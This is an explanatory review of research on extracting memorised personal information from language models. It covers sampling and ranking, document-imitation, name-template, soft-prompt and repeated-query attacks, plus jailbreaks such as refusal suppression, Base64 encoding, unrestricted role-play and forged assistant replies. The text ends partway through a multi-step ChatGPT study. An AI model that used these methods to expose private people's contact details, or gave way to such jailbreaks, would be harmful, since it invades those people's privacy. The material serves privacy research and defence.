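# Prompt attacks that extract memorised personal information from language models

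## What does it mean for a language model to memorise personal information?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it copied from the web. Some of that writing contains personal information (PII), which is data that can be used to identify or contact a particular person, such as a phone number, an email address or a home address. A model memorises specific training text when it stores that text in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can reproduce it later. Extracting that text means recovering it by querying the model, which requires only a way to send the model text and read the reply.

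Memorisation can be useful. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) points out that a model that gives Providence as the capital of Rhode Island has retained something from its training data. Users want models to retain such facts. Memorising details such as one person's phone number is a privacy problem, because these details expose that person and help the model with almost nothing else.

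### How a model produces text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given any run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation *y* after a prompt *p* is therefore a product, one factor per token:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

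If the invented phone number 555-0142 is split into three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the whole number has a probability of about 0.68. A model that assigned equal probability to every seven-digit number would give it a probability of one in ten million.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes memorisation as a model assigning unusually high probability to a specific training sequence. Judging whether a probability is unusually high requires a baseline, because a capable model can predict much text that it has never seen. On Wikipedia articles, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen ten-token endings about 24 per cent as often as endings from its training data. Many phone numbers and email addresses are ten tokens or shorter, so reproducing one correctly does not by itself prove that the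 model memorised it.

Whether memorised text appears in the output also depends on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same continuation, which suits researchers who want a repeatable test. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, sometimes only from the *k* most probable (top-*k* sampling). Under sampling, a phone number with a probability of 0.01 turns up about once in a hundred tries, so an attacker can improve the odds of seeing it by repeating the query. Some memorised text is too improbable to extract with any feasible number of queries. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues could support claims of memorisation for book passages with probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷.

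Training a chatbot takes at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. This produces a base model, which only continues text. Developers then train the base model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, which may include requests for a private person's address. The result is an aligned model. This later training changes which requests the model answers, but a phone number memorised in pretraining can remain in the weights of a model that declines to give it.

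### How personal information gets into the training data

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces how personal information usually gets into training data. Someone, not necessarily the person it concerns, uploads a detail to a website. A crawler copies the site into a web archive, a curator filters the archive into a dataset, and developers download the dataset and train on it. Hong and colleagues audited a random 0.1 per cent of DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from web snapshots from 2014 to 2022.

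Hong and colleagues searched that sample by keyword for résumés and cover letters and found 3,634 images that they could still download. After removing illegible and fake documents, they had 805, and they matched 168 of these to people with a public presence online, mostly through LinkedIn profiles. Scaled up, that makes at least 136,000 such documents in the full collection. Most of the 168 showed contact details, and 112 gave a physical address. Taking a page down does not necessarily help. The auditors traced one military document showing a US social security number to a social media account in the holder's own name, and found the dataset's copy on a different site.

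Developers use CommonPool to train models that connect images with text, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots. The Pile is an open text corpus of 383 billion tokens, and developers used it to train several of the models that memorisation researchers study. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran pattern detectors over the whole corpus and checked a sample of the matches by hand. They estimate that the Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses and roughly 300,000 US and Canadian phone numbers.

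Personal information can also enter the training data through conversations. People type sensitive details into chatbots, and providers may store the chats and use them to update the model, as Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*.

### Three tests of memorisation

Suppose a crawler copied this sentence from a chess club's web page: "To reserve a board, ring the secretary, Odile Marrash, on 555-0142." The club, secretary and number are fictitious. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a model might have memorised the number.

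- **Continuation of a true prefix.** A prefix is the text that a tester gives the model to continue, and a true prefix is the text that preceded the target in the training data. Here the tester supplies the club's sentence up to the word "on" and checks whether the model goes on with 555-0142.
- **Association from a name.** The tester ignores the page, writes a fresh request that contains Marrash's name, and checks whether the number comes back.
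- **Output to a generic request.** The tester asks many times for phone numbers in general, names nobody, and searches the outputs for 555-0142.

The true-prefix test has the most exact definition, which comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains *s* directly after some string *p* of *k* tokens, and the model produces *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. In the example, *s* is the number and *p* is the words before it.

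*Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) was the first paper to distinguish memorisation from association. Under its definition, a model associates information with a person if it produces that information in response to a prompt written by someone without access to the training data. A model may have memorised the digits as the ending of one particular sentence without associating them with Marrash in any other wording.

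Results on real contact details support this. The table also includes a number from *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023). The models are small or old by present standards, so the numbers are best treated as historical results.

| Study | Model | Detail | Recovered from true prefix | Recovered from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | Email | 8.8% | 1.24% at most |
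| *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* | 20 billion parameters | Email | not given | about 3% |
| | | Phone | not given | about 1% |
| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Email | 19.6% | not tested |
| | | Phone | 3.3% | not tested |
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT3, 13 billion parameters | Email | 1.1% | 0.06% |
| | | Phone | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

The results in the true-prefix column vary widely, and the studies differ in too many ways to say why. For example, Luo and colleagues worked in 32 languages on a different corpus, while Subramani and colleagues used only 483 hand-checked items, including IP addresses. But when the same study ran both tests, prompting with the name was far less effective than prompting with the true prefix.

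Generic requests produced few real personal details. From 20,000 outputs per language and type of detail, Luo and colleagues counted 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, a true-positive rate below 0.3 per cent for each. The outputs often included general addresses, such as "info@" addresses, which do not belong to an individual.

Huang and colleagues argue that the true-prefix result overstates the danger. If the training data are private, an attacker does not have the prefix, and if they are public, an attacker who has found the sentence about Marrash can simply read the number at the end of it. The argument is good but has a gap, because some text around personal details is so formulaic that an attacker can reconstruct a usable prefix without having seen the page. In their own experiment, the best name-only prompt, which reached 1.24 per cent, imitated the standard header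 of a forwarded email. A shorter piece of the same header recovered nothing.

### What makes memorisation more likely

Earlier work on OpenAI's GPT-2 had found some 600 memorised passages by hand. Carlini and colleagues set out to measure the effect systematically. They took about 500,000 passages from the Pile, gave GPT-Neo models of four sizes the opening of each, and counted a passage as extractable if the next 50 tokens came out exactly. Three things raised the share:

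- *Model size.* A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points.
- *Repetition.* The more often a passage occurred in the training data, the more often it came out. Passages with only a few copies rarely did.
- *Length of prefix.* The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33 per cent of the passages from 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent from 450.

These percentages come from a sample chosen to favour repeated text, so they show trends but not how much of a corpus a model has memorised. Using a random sample, the researchers estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1 per cent of the Pile. To check that better prediction alone did not explain the effect, they also tested a GPT-2 model of similar size that had never trained on the Pile. It completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model.

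Between the smallest and largest Pythia models that Subramani and colleagues tested, the share of email addresses reproduced exactly rose from 2.3 to 19.6 per cent, while the share of phone numbers stayed low and did not track model size. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists both rare or unique sequences and repeated ones among those that models memorise more. A phone number can be both, because it may appear on only one page that has many copies in the corpus. Nothing else in the corpus helps to predict its digits, so the model can get them right only by storing them, and each copy of the page gives it another chance to do so.

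The main refinement since then is *Hubble*, a set of models that Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built for experiments on memorisation. They inserted synthetic biographies and other texts into the training data at random, up to 256 times each, and trained otherwise identical models with and without them. The same number of copies led to weaker memorisation in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so memorisation depends on how frequent a detail is relative to the whole corpus. It also depends on when the texts appear in training. The finished model had not memorised texts that appeared only in the first quarter, and it memorised texts more strongly when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

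Wei and colleagues also varied what the attacker knows. Attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model came close to 100 per cent accuracy after 16 copies when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, though some of these attacks only required the model to choose among candidate answers. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained only the name, but recovered somewhat when the training data contained many paraphrases of a biography instead of exact copies. So if an attacker has only Odile Marrash's name, ten pages that each give her number in different words may expose her more than ten copies of the club's page.

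### Where a leaked detail comes from, and what the attacker has

When a chatbot prints a correct phone number, the number may come from the model's weights, but it may also come from an earlier message, an uploaded file or the operator's hidden instructions. The system may also have copied it from a web page found through a live search. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats prompts, conversational context and retrieved text as inputs separate from training.

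All three can harm the person, but only a leak from the weights is memorisation. Taking down the page that contains the number stops the model from finding it there by search, but doesn't remove it from the weights of an existing model. Copying from the conversation is not evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-trained OLMo model to repeat passages they placed in the prompt, and it did so equally well whether or not the passages came from its training data.

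Attackers differ in how much of the model they can see. An attacker with white-box access, such as anyone who downloads an open model, can see the weights and internal values as well as the outputs. An attacker with black-box access sees only the inputs and outputs, which Smith and colleagues call the most common situation in practice. Black-box interfaces also vary in how much they show. Wei and colleagues assume one that reports the probabilities of possible next tokens, which an ordinary chat window does not show.

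The usual attacker therefore has a chat window or a programming interface, and perhaps a name. A researcher running a true-prefix test has the training corpus and can check whether the phone number the model produced is correct. An output is a verified leak if someone has matched it to the training data or to the person's true details. An attacker without the corpus sees only a plausible phone number and has to find another way to check whether it is Marrash's.

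## How do prompts draw memorised details from a model without safety training?

A base model has not been trained to refuse requests, so a prompt only has to make the memorised text a probable continuation. Some attacks collect whatever personal details come out, and others target one named person. Most of the experiments use small or old open models. Several of these have public training data, so researchers can check whether an email address in the output was in the corpus.

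### Sampling widely and ranking the output

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) found some 600 memorised passages in GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit, and the model's prediction error was only about 10 per cent lower on that text than on unseen text. An overfitted model would show a much larger gap, so many people at the time doubted that a model like GPT-2 could leak its training data. But the 10 per cent is an average, and GPT-2 predicted some passages far better than that.

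The attacker in this study can query the model and see the probabilities it assigns, but not its weights. They generate a lot of text, rank it, and check the top of the ranking.

In the simplest version of the first step, the researchers gave GPT-2 only the marker that opens a new document and generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens, drawing each token from the 40 most probable. The output was repetitive, and several hundred samples were copies of one streaming site's user guidelines. Two variations, also with 200,000 samples each, produced more variety. One flattened the probabilities at the start of each sample, so that unusual openings came up more often, and returned them to normal over the first 20 tokens. The other began each sample with five to ten tokens from a random web page.

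The second step looks for samples to which the model assigns surprisingly high probability. The basic measure is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens x₁, …, xₙ it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all *n* tokens. With the token probabilities used earlier for the invented number 555-0142 (0.9, 0.8 and 0.95), the perplexity is about 1.13. The lowest possible value is 1, which means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A model that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens at each step would have a perplexity of 1,000.

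Low perplexity alone is a poor sign of memorisation. GPT-2 gave low perplexity to the numbers from 1 to 100 and to phrases repeated over and over. When the researchers ranked the plain samples by perplexity and inspected 100 from near the top, only 9 contained memorised text.

They therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text was. One such measure was the text's size after compression with zlib, an ordinary program that shortens files by exploiting repetition. A phrase repeated fifty times compresses to almost nothing, while a name followed by a street address and a phone number hardly compresses at all. The researchers divided the logarithm of the perplexity by the compressed size in bits and looked at the samples with the smallest ratios. A sample ranks high if GPT-2 predicts it well even though zlib cannot shorten it much. Other rankings compared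 GPT-2's perplexity with that of its two smaller versions, which have less capacity to memorise, or with its own perplexity on a lower-case copy of the text. The last ranking used the lowest perplexity in any stretch of 50 tokens, to catch a memorised fragment inside unrelated text.

The researchers combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, making 18 combinations. From each, they took 100 of the top 1,000 samples, for 1,800 candidates in total. They searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI then compared the candidates with the training data. This confirmed 604 distinct memorised passages, about one candidate in three. The best combination used web-page openings as prompts and ranked the results with zlib, and 67 of its 100 candidates were memorised.

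Most of the 604 samples were harmless, such as news headlines, error logs and software licences. Contact details appeared in 32 of them, 16 for businesses and 16 for private individuals. One sample contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

Sixteen private individuals among 1,800 candidates is a low yield, partly because of how the candidates were ranked. The zlib ranking was the most accurate overall, but it mostly surfaced common text and found only one string of random-looking characters, while the comparison with the smallest GPT-2 found 13. A phone number is more like such a string than like a news headline, so the most accurate ranking is not necessarily the best one for finding personal information.

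Random sampling also missed much of what GPT-2 had memorised. Carlini and colleagues found 273 memorised passages by prompting the model with the openings of web pages. GPT-2 did not reliably reproduce any of them when given the same opening again, but it reproduced nearly all of them with high probability when given all the text that preceded the memorised part.

### Imitating documents that contain contact details

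Most queries that use random openings return news and licences. An attacker who wants contact details can instead imitate a type of document that is full of them. Makhlouf and colleagues did this with emails from Enron, an American energy company. About half a million messages from its employees are public, and the Pile includes a processed copy. Their prompt was a blank email header, with labels for fields such as sender, recipient and subject.

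In runs of 5,000 such prompts, GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, produced an average of 374 distinct email addresses that occur in the Enron part of the Pile, or about one for every 13 prompts. These verified leaks made up 7.5 per cent of the 4,963 distinct strings in email format that an average run produced. The researchers checked only against Enron addresses, so real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile did not count. GPT-J may also have built some of the 374 from a common naming pattern rather than copied them.

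The blank header drew nearly as many email addresses as real training text. Prompts made from the first twelve words of actual Enron emails drew 413 addresses per run, and the difference between the two methods was well within the variation between runs. Real text was better at extracting phone numbers, drawing 180 per run compared with 76 for the blank header. Sentences that invite the reader to send an email drew 114 real addresses, far fewer than either method. With those sentences, the smaller GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote 1,632 address-like strings per run, of which 27 were real.

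For Enron emails, an attacker can write a useful prefix knowing only what an email looks like. But a blank header contains no names, so the attacker gets some people's addresses and cannot choose whose.

Across four Pythia models that differ only in size, the number of verified addresses per run rose from 1 at 70 million parameters to 6 at 160 million, 88 at 410 million and 263 at 1.4 billion. The larger models wrote more address-like strings, and the share verified as real rose from 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 4.1 per cent for the largest.

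Repetition mattered even more. Across all 63 runs combined, covering seven models and three types of prompt, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occur once in the Enron data and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occur at least 50 times. The recovery rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences and then rose steeply. Phone numbers followed the same pattern, with a recovery rate of 1.4 per cent for those that occur once and 26.3 per cent for those that occur at least 46 times. An address in an email signature accumulates copies quickly because every message and quoted reply repeats it.

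A model can memorise text that is repeated within a single document. One page in GPT-2's training data listed links to Reddit posts, some many times. Carlini and colleagues found that the largest GPT-2 model could reproduce every link they tested that occurred at least 33 times on that page, while the smallest reproduced none from the same prompt.

### Aiming at one person

An attacker who wants the phone number of Odile Marrash, the fictitious chess club secretary, needs a prompt that identifies her. Targeted attacks differ mainly in what the attacker must already have. Huang and colleagues compared three such attacks on the GPT-Neo models, using 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus. They left out addresses at Enron's own domain because a model can guess those from the name.

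The first attack supplies the true prefix. The largest model's success rate was 8.8 per cent with a 200-token prefix and 5.5 per cent with a 50-token prefix. The attacker needs only black-box access to the model, but must also have the training text, which normally contains the address itself. Anonymised records are an exception. If a hospital trains a model on patient letters and someone obtains copies with the names blacked out, the words before each gap are true prefixes. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker of this kind.

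The second attack needs only a name, which the attacker inserts into a fixed template. Two plainly worded templates each recovered 1 of the 3,238 addresses from the largest GPT-Neo, while the template styled as a forwarded-email header recovered 40. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 3,238 addresses that were not in the training data, the success rate fell from 1.24 to 0.19 per cent, so guessing accounts for only a small part of the 40.

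In the third attack, the prompt lists several other people with their correct email addresses, all in the same wording, and ends with the target's name. A model that continues the pattern will write an address. The attacker must already have a few correct pairs to use as examples. With five examples, the largest model got 19 addresses right, fewer than with the forwarded-email header. Accuracy rose to 37 per cent when the examples shared the target's email domain. However, a simple rule that built addresses from names and the same examples reached 47 per cent, so this result is weak evidence of memorisation.

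Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023) developed *ProPILE*, a tool that lets people test whether a model exposes their own details. A user enters some of these details, and the tool prompts the model for one the user left out. They demonstrated the tool on OPT-1.3B, a Meta model trained on the Pile. They also introduced an attack that uses learned soft prompts and requires white-box access.

A soft prompt is a series of embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them, but these embeddings need not correspond to any real token. The attacker places the soft prompt in front of a template containing a name and measures how much probability the model assigns to that person's known address. The attacker then uses the model's internal values to calculate how to change the numbers in the soft prompt to raise that probability, and repeats this for other people whose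 addresses are known. The model's weights stay the same. Finally, the attacker places the finished soft prompt in front of a template containing the target's name.

In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) tested all four attacks the same way on GPT-J-6B. In the existing Enron benchmark, 3,333 people shared only 404 email domains, so examples could reveal a target's domain. The researchers kept one person per domain and removed unclear names, leaving 308 targets and 64 people whose details the attacker may know. They also tested their own method, PII-Compass, which places the text that preceded another person's address in front of the name template.

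| Attack | What the attacker needs | Access | Best single query | Correct at least once in many queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prefix | Training text before the target's address | Black-box | 15.6% | 39.0% (256 queries) |
| Name template | Target's name | Black-box | 2.6% | 14.0% (256 queries) |
| Worked examples | Target's name; other people's names and addresses | Black-box | 8.1% | 23.4% (440 queries) |
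| Soft prompt | Target's name; other people's names and addresses | White-box | 8.1% | 21.7% (164 queries) |
| PII-Compass | Target's name; training text before other people's addresses | Black-box | 8.8% | 26.0% (256 queries) |

Attackers who knew other people's details did considerably better, but access to the model's weights gave no clear advantage over worked examples. The single-query figures are for the best setting of each attack, and the settings mattered a great deal. Two well-chosen examples could do about as well as 32, and PII-Compass's success rate varied by up to 8 percentage points depending on whose text the prompt borrowed. An attacker cannot tell in advance which examples or borrowed text will work best, so a typical single attempt would do worse than the table suggests.

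Nakka and colleagues also replaced the known people with invented ones at invented domains, and the worked examples and soft prompts then recovered notably fewer addresses. If the examples had only shown the model what format to use, invented people should have worked just as well.

### Repeating the query

Repeating a prompt helps only under sampling, where each answer is a new draw. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's answers to a prompt contain Marrash's number. The probability that 50 independent answers all lack it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the probability that at least one contains it is about 64 per cent.

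Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, turned this calculation into a definition. Let *q* be the probability that a single query produces the target exactly. The target is (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if *n* independent queries produce it at least once with a probability of at least *p*:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

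If *q* is 0.02, an attacker needs 149 queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the number. If *q* is 0.0001, the attacker needs about 30,000. A tester who knows the target can calculate *q* from one pass through the model instead of sending all these queries. The pass gives the probability of each token in the target, and *q* is the product of those probabilities.

The older definition counts text as memorised only if greedy decoding reproduces it, so it can miss text that is easy to extract. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the most probable token matched the training text for the first 36 tokens of a 50-token ending. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one and never returned to the original text. But sampling produced the whole ending with a probability of 16.2 per cent, so an attacker would need about six tries on average.

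To measure how often this happens, the researchers gave Pythia models the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 Enron passages. With greedy decoding, the 2.8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 50 tokens for 1.3 per cent of the passages. With sampling and an unlimited number of queries, the figure levelled off at 9.04 per cent. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the two figures were 3.07 and 16.07 per cent. The sampling figures level off because the researchers sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so no number of queries will produce a passage that contains a token outside the top 40.

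With enough attempts, a model might also produce text it has never seen. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 10,000 emails from a spam collection outside the training data. The share of emails with at least a 10 per cent chance of appearing stayed effectively zero until the number of queries passed 50,000. This supports reading the Enron results as memorisation, but the test used 50-token passages. A phone number is much shorter, so a chance match is more likely.

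The greedy figure can also overstate the risk when users send few queries. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, sampling needed more than 17 queries per passage to match the greedy rate, even when the researchers required only a 50% chance of success. An operator could reduce extraction by limiting the number of queries, and *PrivacyGuard* (2025) suggests using curves of extraction rate against query count to estimate what an attacker could extract within a given limit. These limits don't restrict anyone who has downloaded an open model.

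The fivefold increase reported in *PII-Scope* comes from the name template. Nakka and colleagues made 256 queries for each of the 308 targets, sampling 64 answers to each of four templates, and counted a success if any answer contained the correct address. They succeeded for 14.0 per cent of the targets (about 43 people), compared with 2.6 per cent (8 people) for the best single query, a 5.4-fold increase. The size of the increase depends partly on the baseline. A single query with greedy decoding had recovered 3.9 per cent in another of their tests, and compared with that result the increase is about 3.6-fold. Success rates for the other attacks in the table rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and the rate for the name template on Pythia 6.9B rose by a factor of 3.9.

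The single-query rate of 2.6 per cent is an average over people whose risks differ greatly, so it should not be put into the formula. A few addresses come out often, but most have a probability close to zero of appearing in any one answer. If every target's address had a 2.6 per cent chance of appearing in each answer, 64 answers to the best template would expose about 81 per cent of the targets, whereas all four templates together exposed 14 per cent. Repetition mainly exposes people whose details the model has memorised to some degree but does not produce on the first try.

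An attacker who succeeds in this test also has up to 256 answers, of which perhaps one is correct, and must still work out which is the person's real detail. Nakka and colleagues point out that an attacker could sometimes do this by sending an email or ringing the number.

Attackers who can tell which answers are right can reuse them in later attempts. Nakka and colleagues simulated this with soft prompts over ten rounds. After each round, they added the correctly extracted addresses to the known pairs and retrained the soft prompt. The average success rate for the four templates rose from between 4.0 and 7.3 per cent after the first round to between 8.3 and 10.5 per cent after the tenth, with little gain after the fifth. Reuse raised the rate by less than repeated sampling did, and the simulation assumed that the attacker always knew which answers were correct.

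### Why fine-tuned models leak more

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Nakka and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on the Enron emails, going through the data twice, and repeated their attacks. With 256 queries per person, the name template recovered 58.1 per cent of the addresses, up from 14.0 per cent before fine-tuning. The true prefix recovered 73.1 per cent.

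Two differences from pretraining help explain the increase. Enron emails are a small part of the Pile but made up the whole fine-tuning dataset, and GPT-J trained on them last. In the Hubble experiments, models memorised text more strongly when it appeared more often relative to the size of the corpus or later in training. GPT-J had already trained on Enron emails in the Pile, so some of the increase may also come from further exposure to the same text.

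Prompts can extract a detail that appeared only once in a model's training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that, when the prompt supplied the prefix, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 33.5 per cent of the phone numbers that appeared only once in its fine-tuning data, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B reproduced 44.8 per cent. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered only 1.4 per cent of the phone numbers that occur once in the Enron data, but most of their prompts did not contain the text around any particular number.

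Guessing does not explain this kind of leakage. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), researchers fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right, on part of the Enron corpus. When prompted with the preceding text, the model recovered 1.95 per cent of the email addresses in the messages used for fine-tuning and 0.12 per cent of those in messages left out of it.

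Many fine-tuning tasks don't train a model to reproduce personal details. For example, a hospital might train a model to write a follow-up care plan from a discharge letter. The patient's name appears in the input letter but not in the plan. Szep and colleagues tested whether models memorise names in this situation. Their largest real dataset was 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. After fine-tuning, they gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it produced the name. An easier version of the test also supplied the name's first letter.

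Fine-tuning had mixed results. In the easier test, Llama 3.2 1B produced 25 correct names before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, but only 15 were distinct in each case. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83 correct names to 48, and fine-tuning did not consistently increase the count for any of the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The effect on probabilities was clearer. The fine-tuned model generally gave the same names higher probability than the base model did, although few of them became extractable.

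Szep and colleagues also counted outputs that matched any name in the dataset, whether or not it was the right name for that record. Matches from Llama 3.2 3B rose from 945 to 4,803. A match does not necessarily show memorisation, because the 1-billion-parameter model produced 1,940 matches before it had trained on any of these private records. Those matches presumably came from common names or from names already in the prompt.

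Their most surprising finding was that a name's frequency in the discharge summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers made its training adjustments about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more than frequency. The length of training may also help explain the contrast with the Enron results. Szep and colleagues went through their datasets 10 to 25 times, so a model could encounter even a name that occurs once as often as a base model encounters a moderately repeated address in pretraining.

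## How do crafted queries get past a chatbot's refusal?

The attacks described so far target models that continue whatever text they receive. If someone asks an aligned model for Odile Marrash's phone number, it will probably decline for privacy reasons, and it can give the same refusal whether or not it has memorised her number, 555-0142. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make the model answer anyway, but the answer leaks her personal information only if the number is correct.

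### Why a refusal can hide a memorised detail

A model writes its reply one token at a time, so it usually starts to agree or decline before it reaches the number. Leaving aside unusual replies, the probability of the number is a product of two factors:

P(number | request) = P(agreeing start | request) × P(number | request, agreeing start)

Suppose a model that follows instructions but has had no safety training begins to agree to 90 per cent of requests for a memorised number, and gives the number in 60 per cent of the replies that begin this way. The number then appears in 54 per cent of all replies. If safety training cuts the first rate to 0.1 per cent and leaves the second unchanged, the number appears in 0.06 per cent of replies, and an ordinary user will almost never see it. But the model would still give the number 60 per cent of the time once it had begun to agree, so an attacker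 only needs to raise the first rate.

Common training methods do little to change the second factor. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose training method was the basis for GPT-4's. Its training objective rewards good answers, but it also penalises the model for moving far from its original probabilities and rewards it for continuing to predict pretraining text. The last two terms protect the model's general abilities and probably help to preserve memorised details too.

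*PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (Nakka, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that refusal and stored knowledge are separable. The researchers altered the internal values of three open models while the models processed a question, and obtained some true private facts about public figures that the models had withheld.

### Two explanations of why jailbreaks work

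*Jailbroken* proposed two explanations that later papers still use. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make the first two aims conflict with the third. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it has never learnt to refuse.

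The researchers built attacks from each explanation and tried them on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. One attack tells the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal seldom comes after such an opening. GPT-4 answered 22 per cent of the requests under this attack and 3 per cent without it. The rate was 6 per cent when the researchers asked for a plain greeting instead, so the wording of the opening mattered. Another attack forbids the words and phrases that refusals usually contain. GPT-4 answered 25 per cent of the requests under these rules and none when the researchers reversed them.

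To test mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and asked for encoded replies. GPT-4 answered 34 per cent of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 38 per cent. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3 per cent, and 91 per cent of its replies were unclear, because it mostly could not read the encoding. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack if its safety training does not keep up with its abilities. They argue that scale alone will not fix either problem.

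Combinations of attacks worked best, and the strongest succeeded on 94 per cent of the requests with GPT-4 and 81 per cent with Claude v1.3. For each model, every request succeeded with at least one attack. Claude v1.3 refused every request framed as role-play, and some evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained it to do so, but it was still vulnerable to the other attacks.

Both explanations are still hypotheses. The researchers could not inspect the weights or training data of GPT-4 and Claude, so they could confirm the explanations only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons safeguards fail as insufficiently understood. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) extends both explanations to multi-turn conversations. Following instructions from one turn to the next is part of being helpful, and safety training included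 few such conversations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a model can resist several attack techniques separately but fail when they are combined, and reports that the results support mismatched generalisation.

Most of this evidence concerns harmful advice, and the *Jailbroken* tests counted any on-topic answer as a success for the attacker, whether or not it was accurate. The researchers also tried two requests for personal information. Several attacks worked, but GPT-4 sometimes complied without any jailbreak, so the test shows little about how much the attacks helped. One popular role-play prompt worked on 75 per cent of the harmful requests with GPT-4 but on neither request for personal information. A jailbreak's success rate on harmful advice is therefore a poor guide to whether it will extract personal information.

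### The multi-step attack on ChatGPT

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, checked a chatbot's answers against real contact details. They tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in March 2023 through its programming interface, where they could see only the text it produced. They used three kinds of prompt:

- The direct prompt names a person and asks for their email address or phone number. The question template also has a slot for a "domain", a term the paper uses for things such as a company's name.
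- The role-play prompt first tells the model to act as a version of itself without restrictions. The attacker keeps the model's reply in the conversation and then asks the direct question.
- The multi-step prompt contains the same role-play text, but the attacker also writes the model's reply, in which it accepts the role. The direct question comes next, followed by a sentence that invites the model to guess if it does not know the answer or has ethical objections.

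The forged reply fits the idea of competing objectives, because a refusal would be an unlikely continuation of a conversation in which the model already appears to agree. The attack requires an interface that lets the user write earlier messages in the model's name. An ordinary chat window does not allow this, and *Jailbroken* excluded it from its attacks.

Li and colleagues also tried two ways of choosing among several answers. They ran the multi-step prompt five times for each person, using random sampling. Then they either asked the model to pick one of the five answers or took the most frequent answer, breaking ties at random.

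The researchers targeted the email addresses of three groups: 88 people whose addresses at Enron's own domain appear frequently in the Enron emails, 100 people whose addresses at other domains appear there infrequently, and 50 computer science professors whose addresses came from university web pages. The researchers could not see the training data, but they thought it likely included the Enron emails because several popular websites host them.

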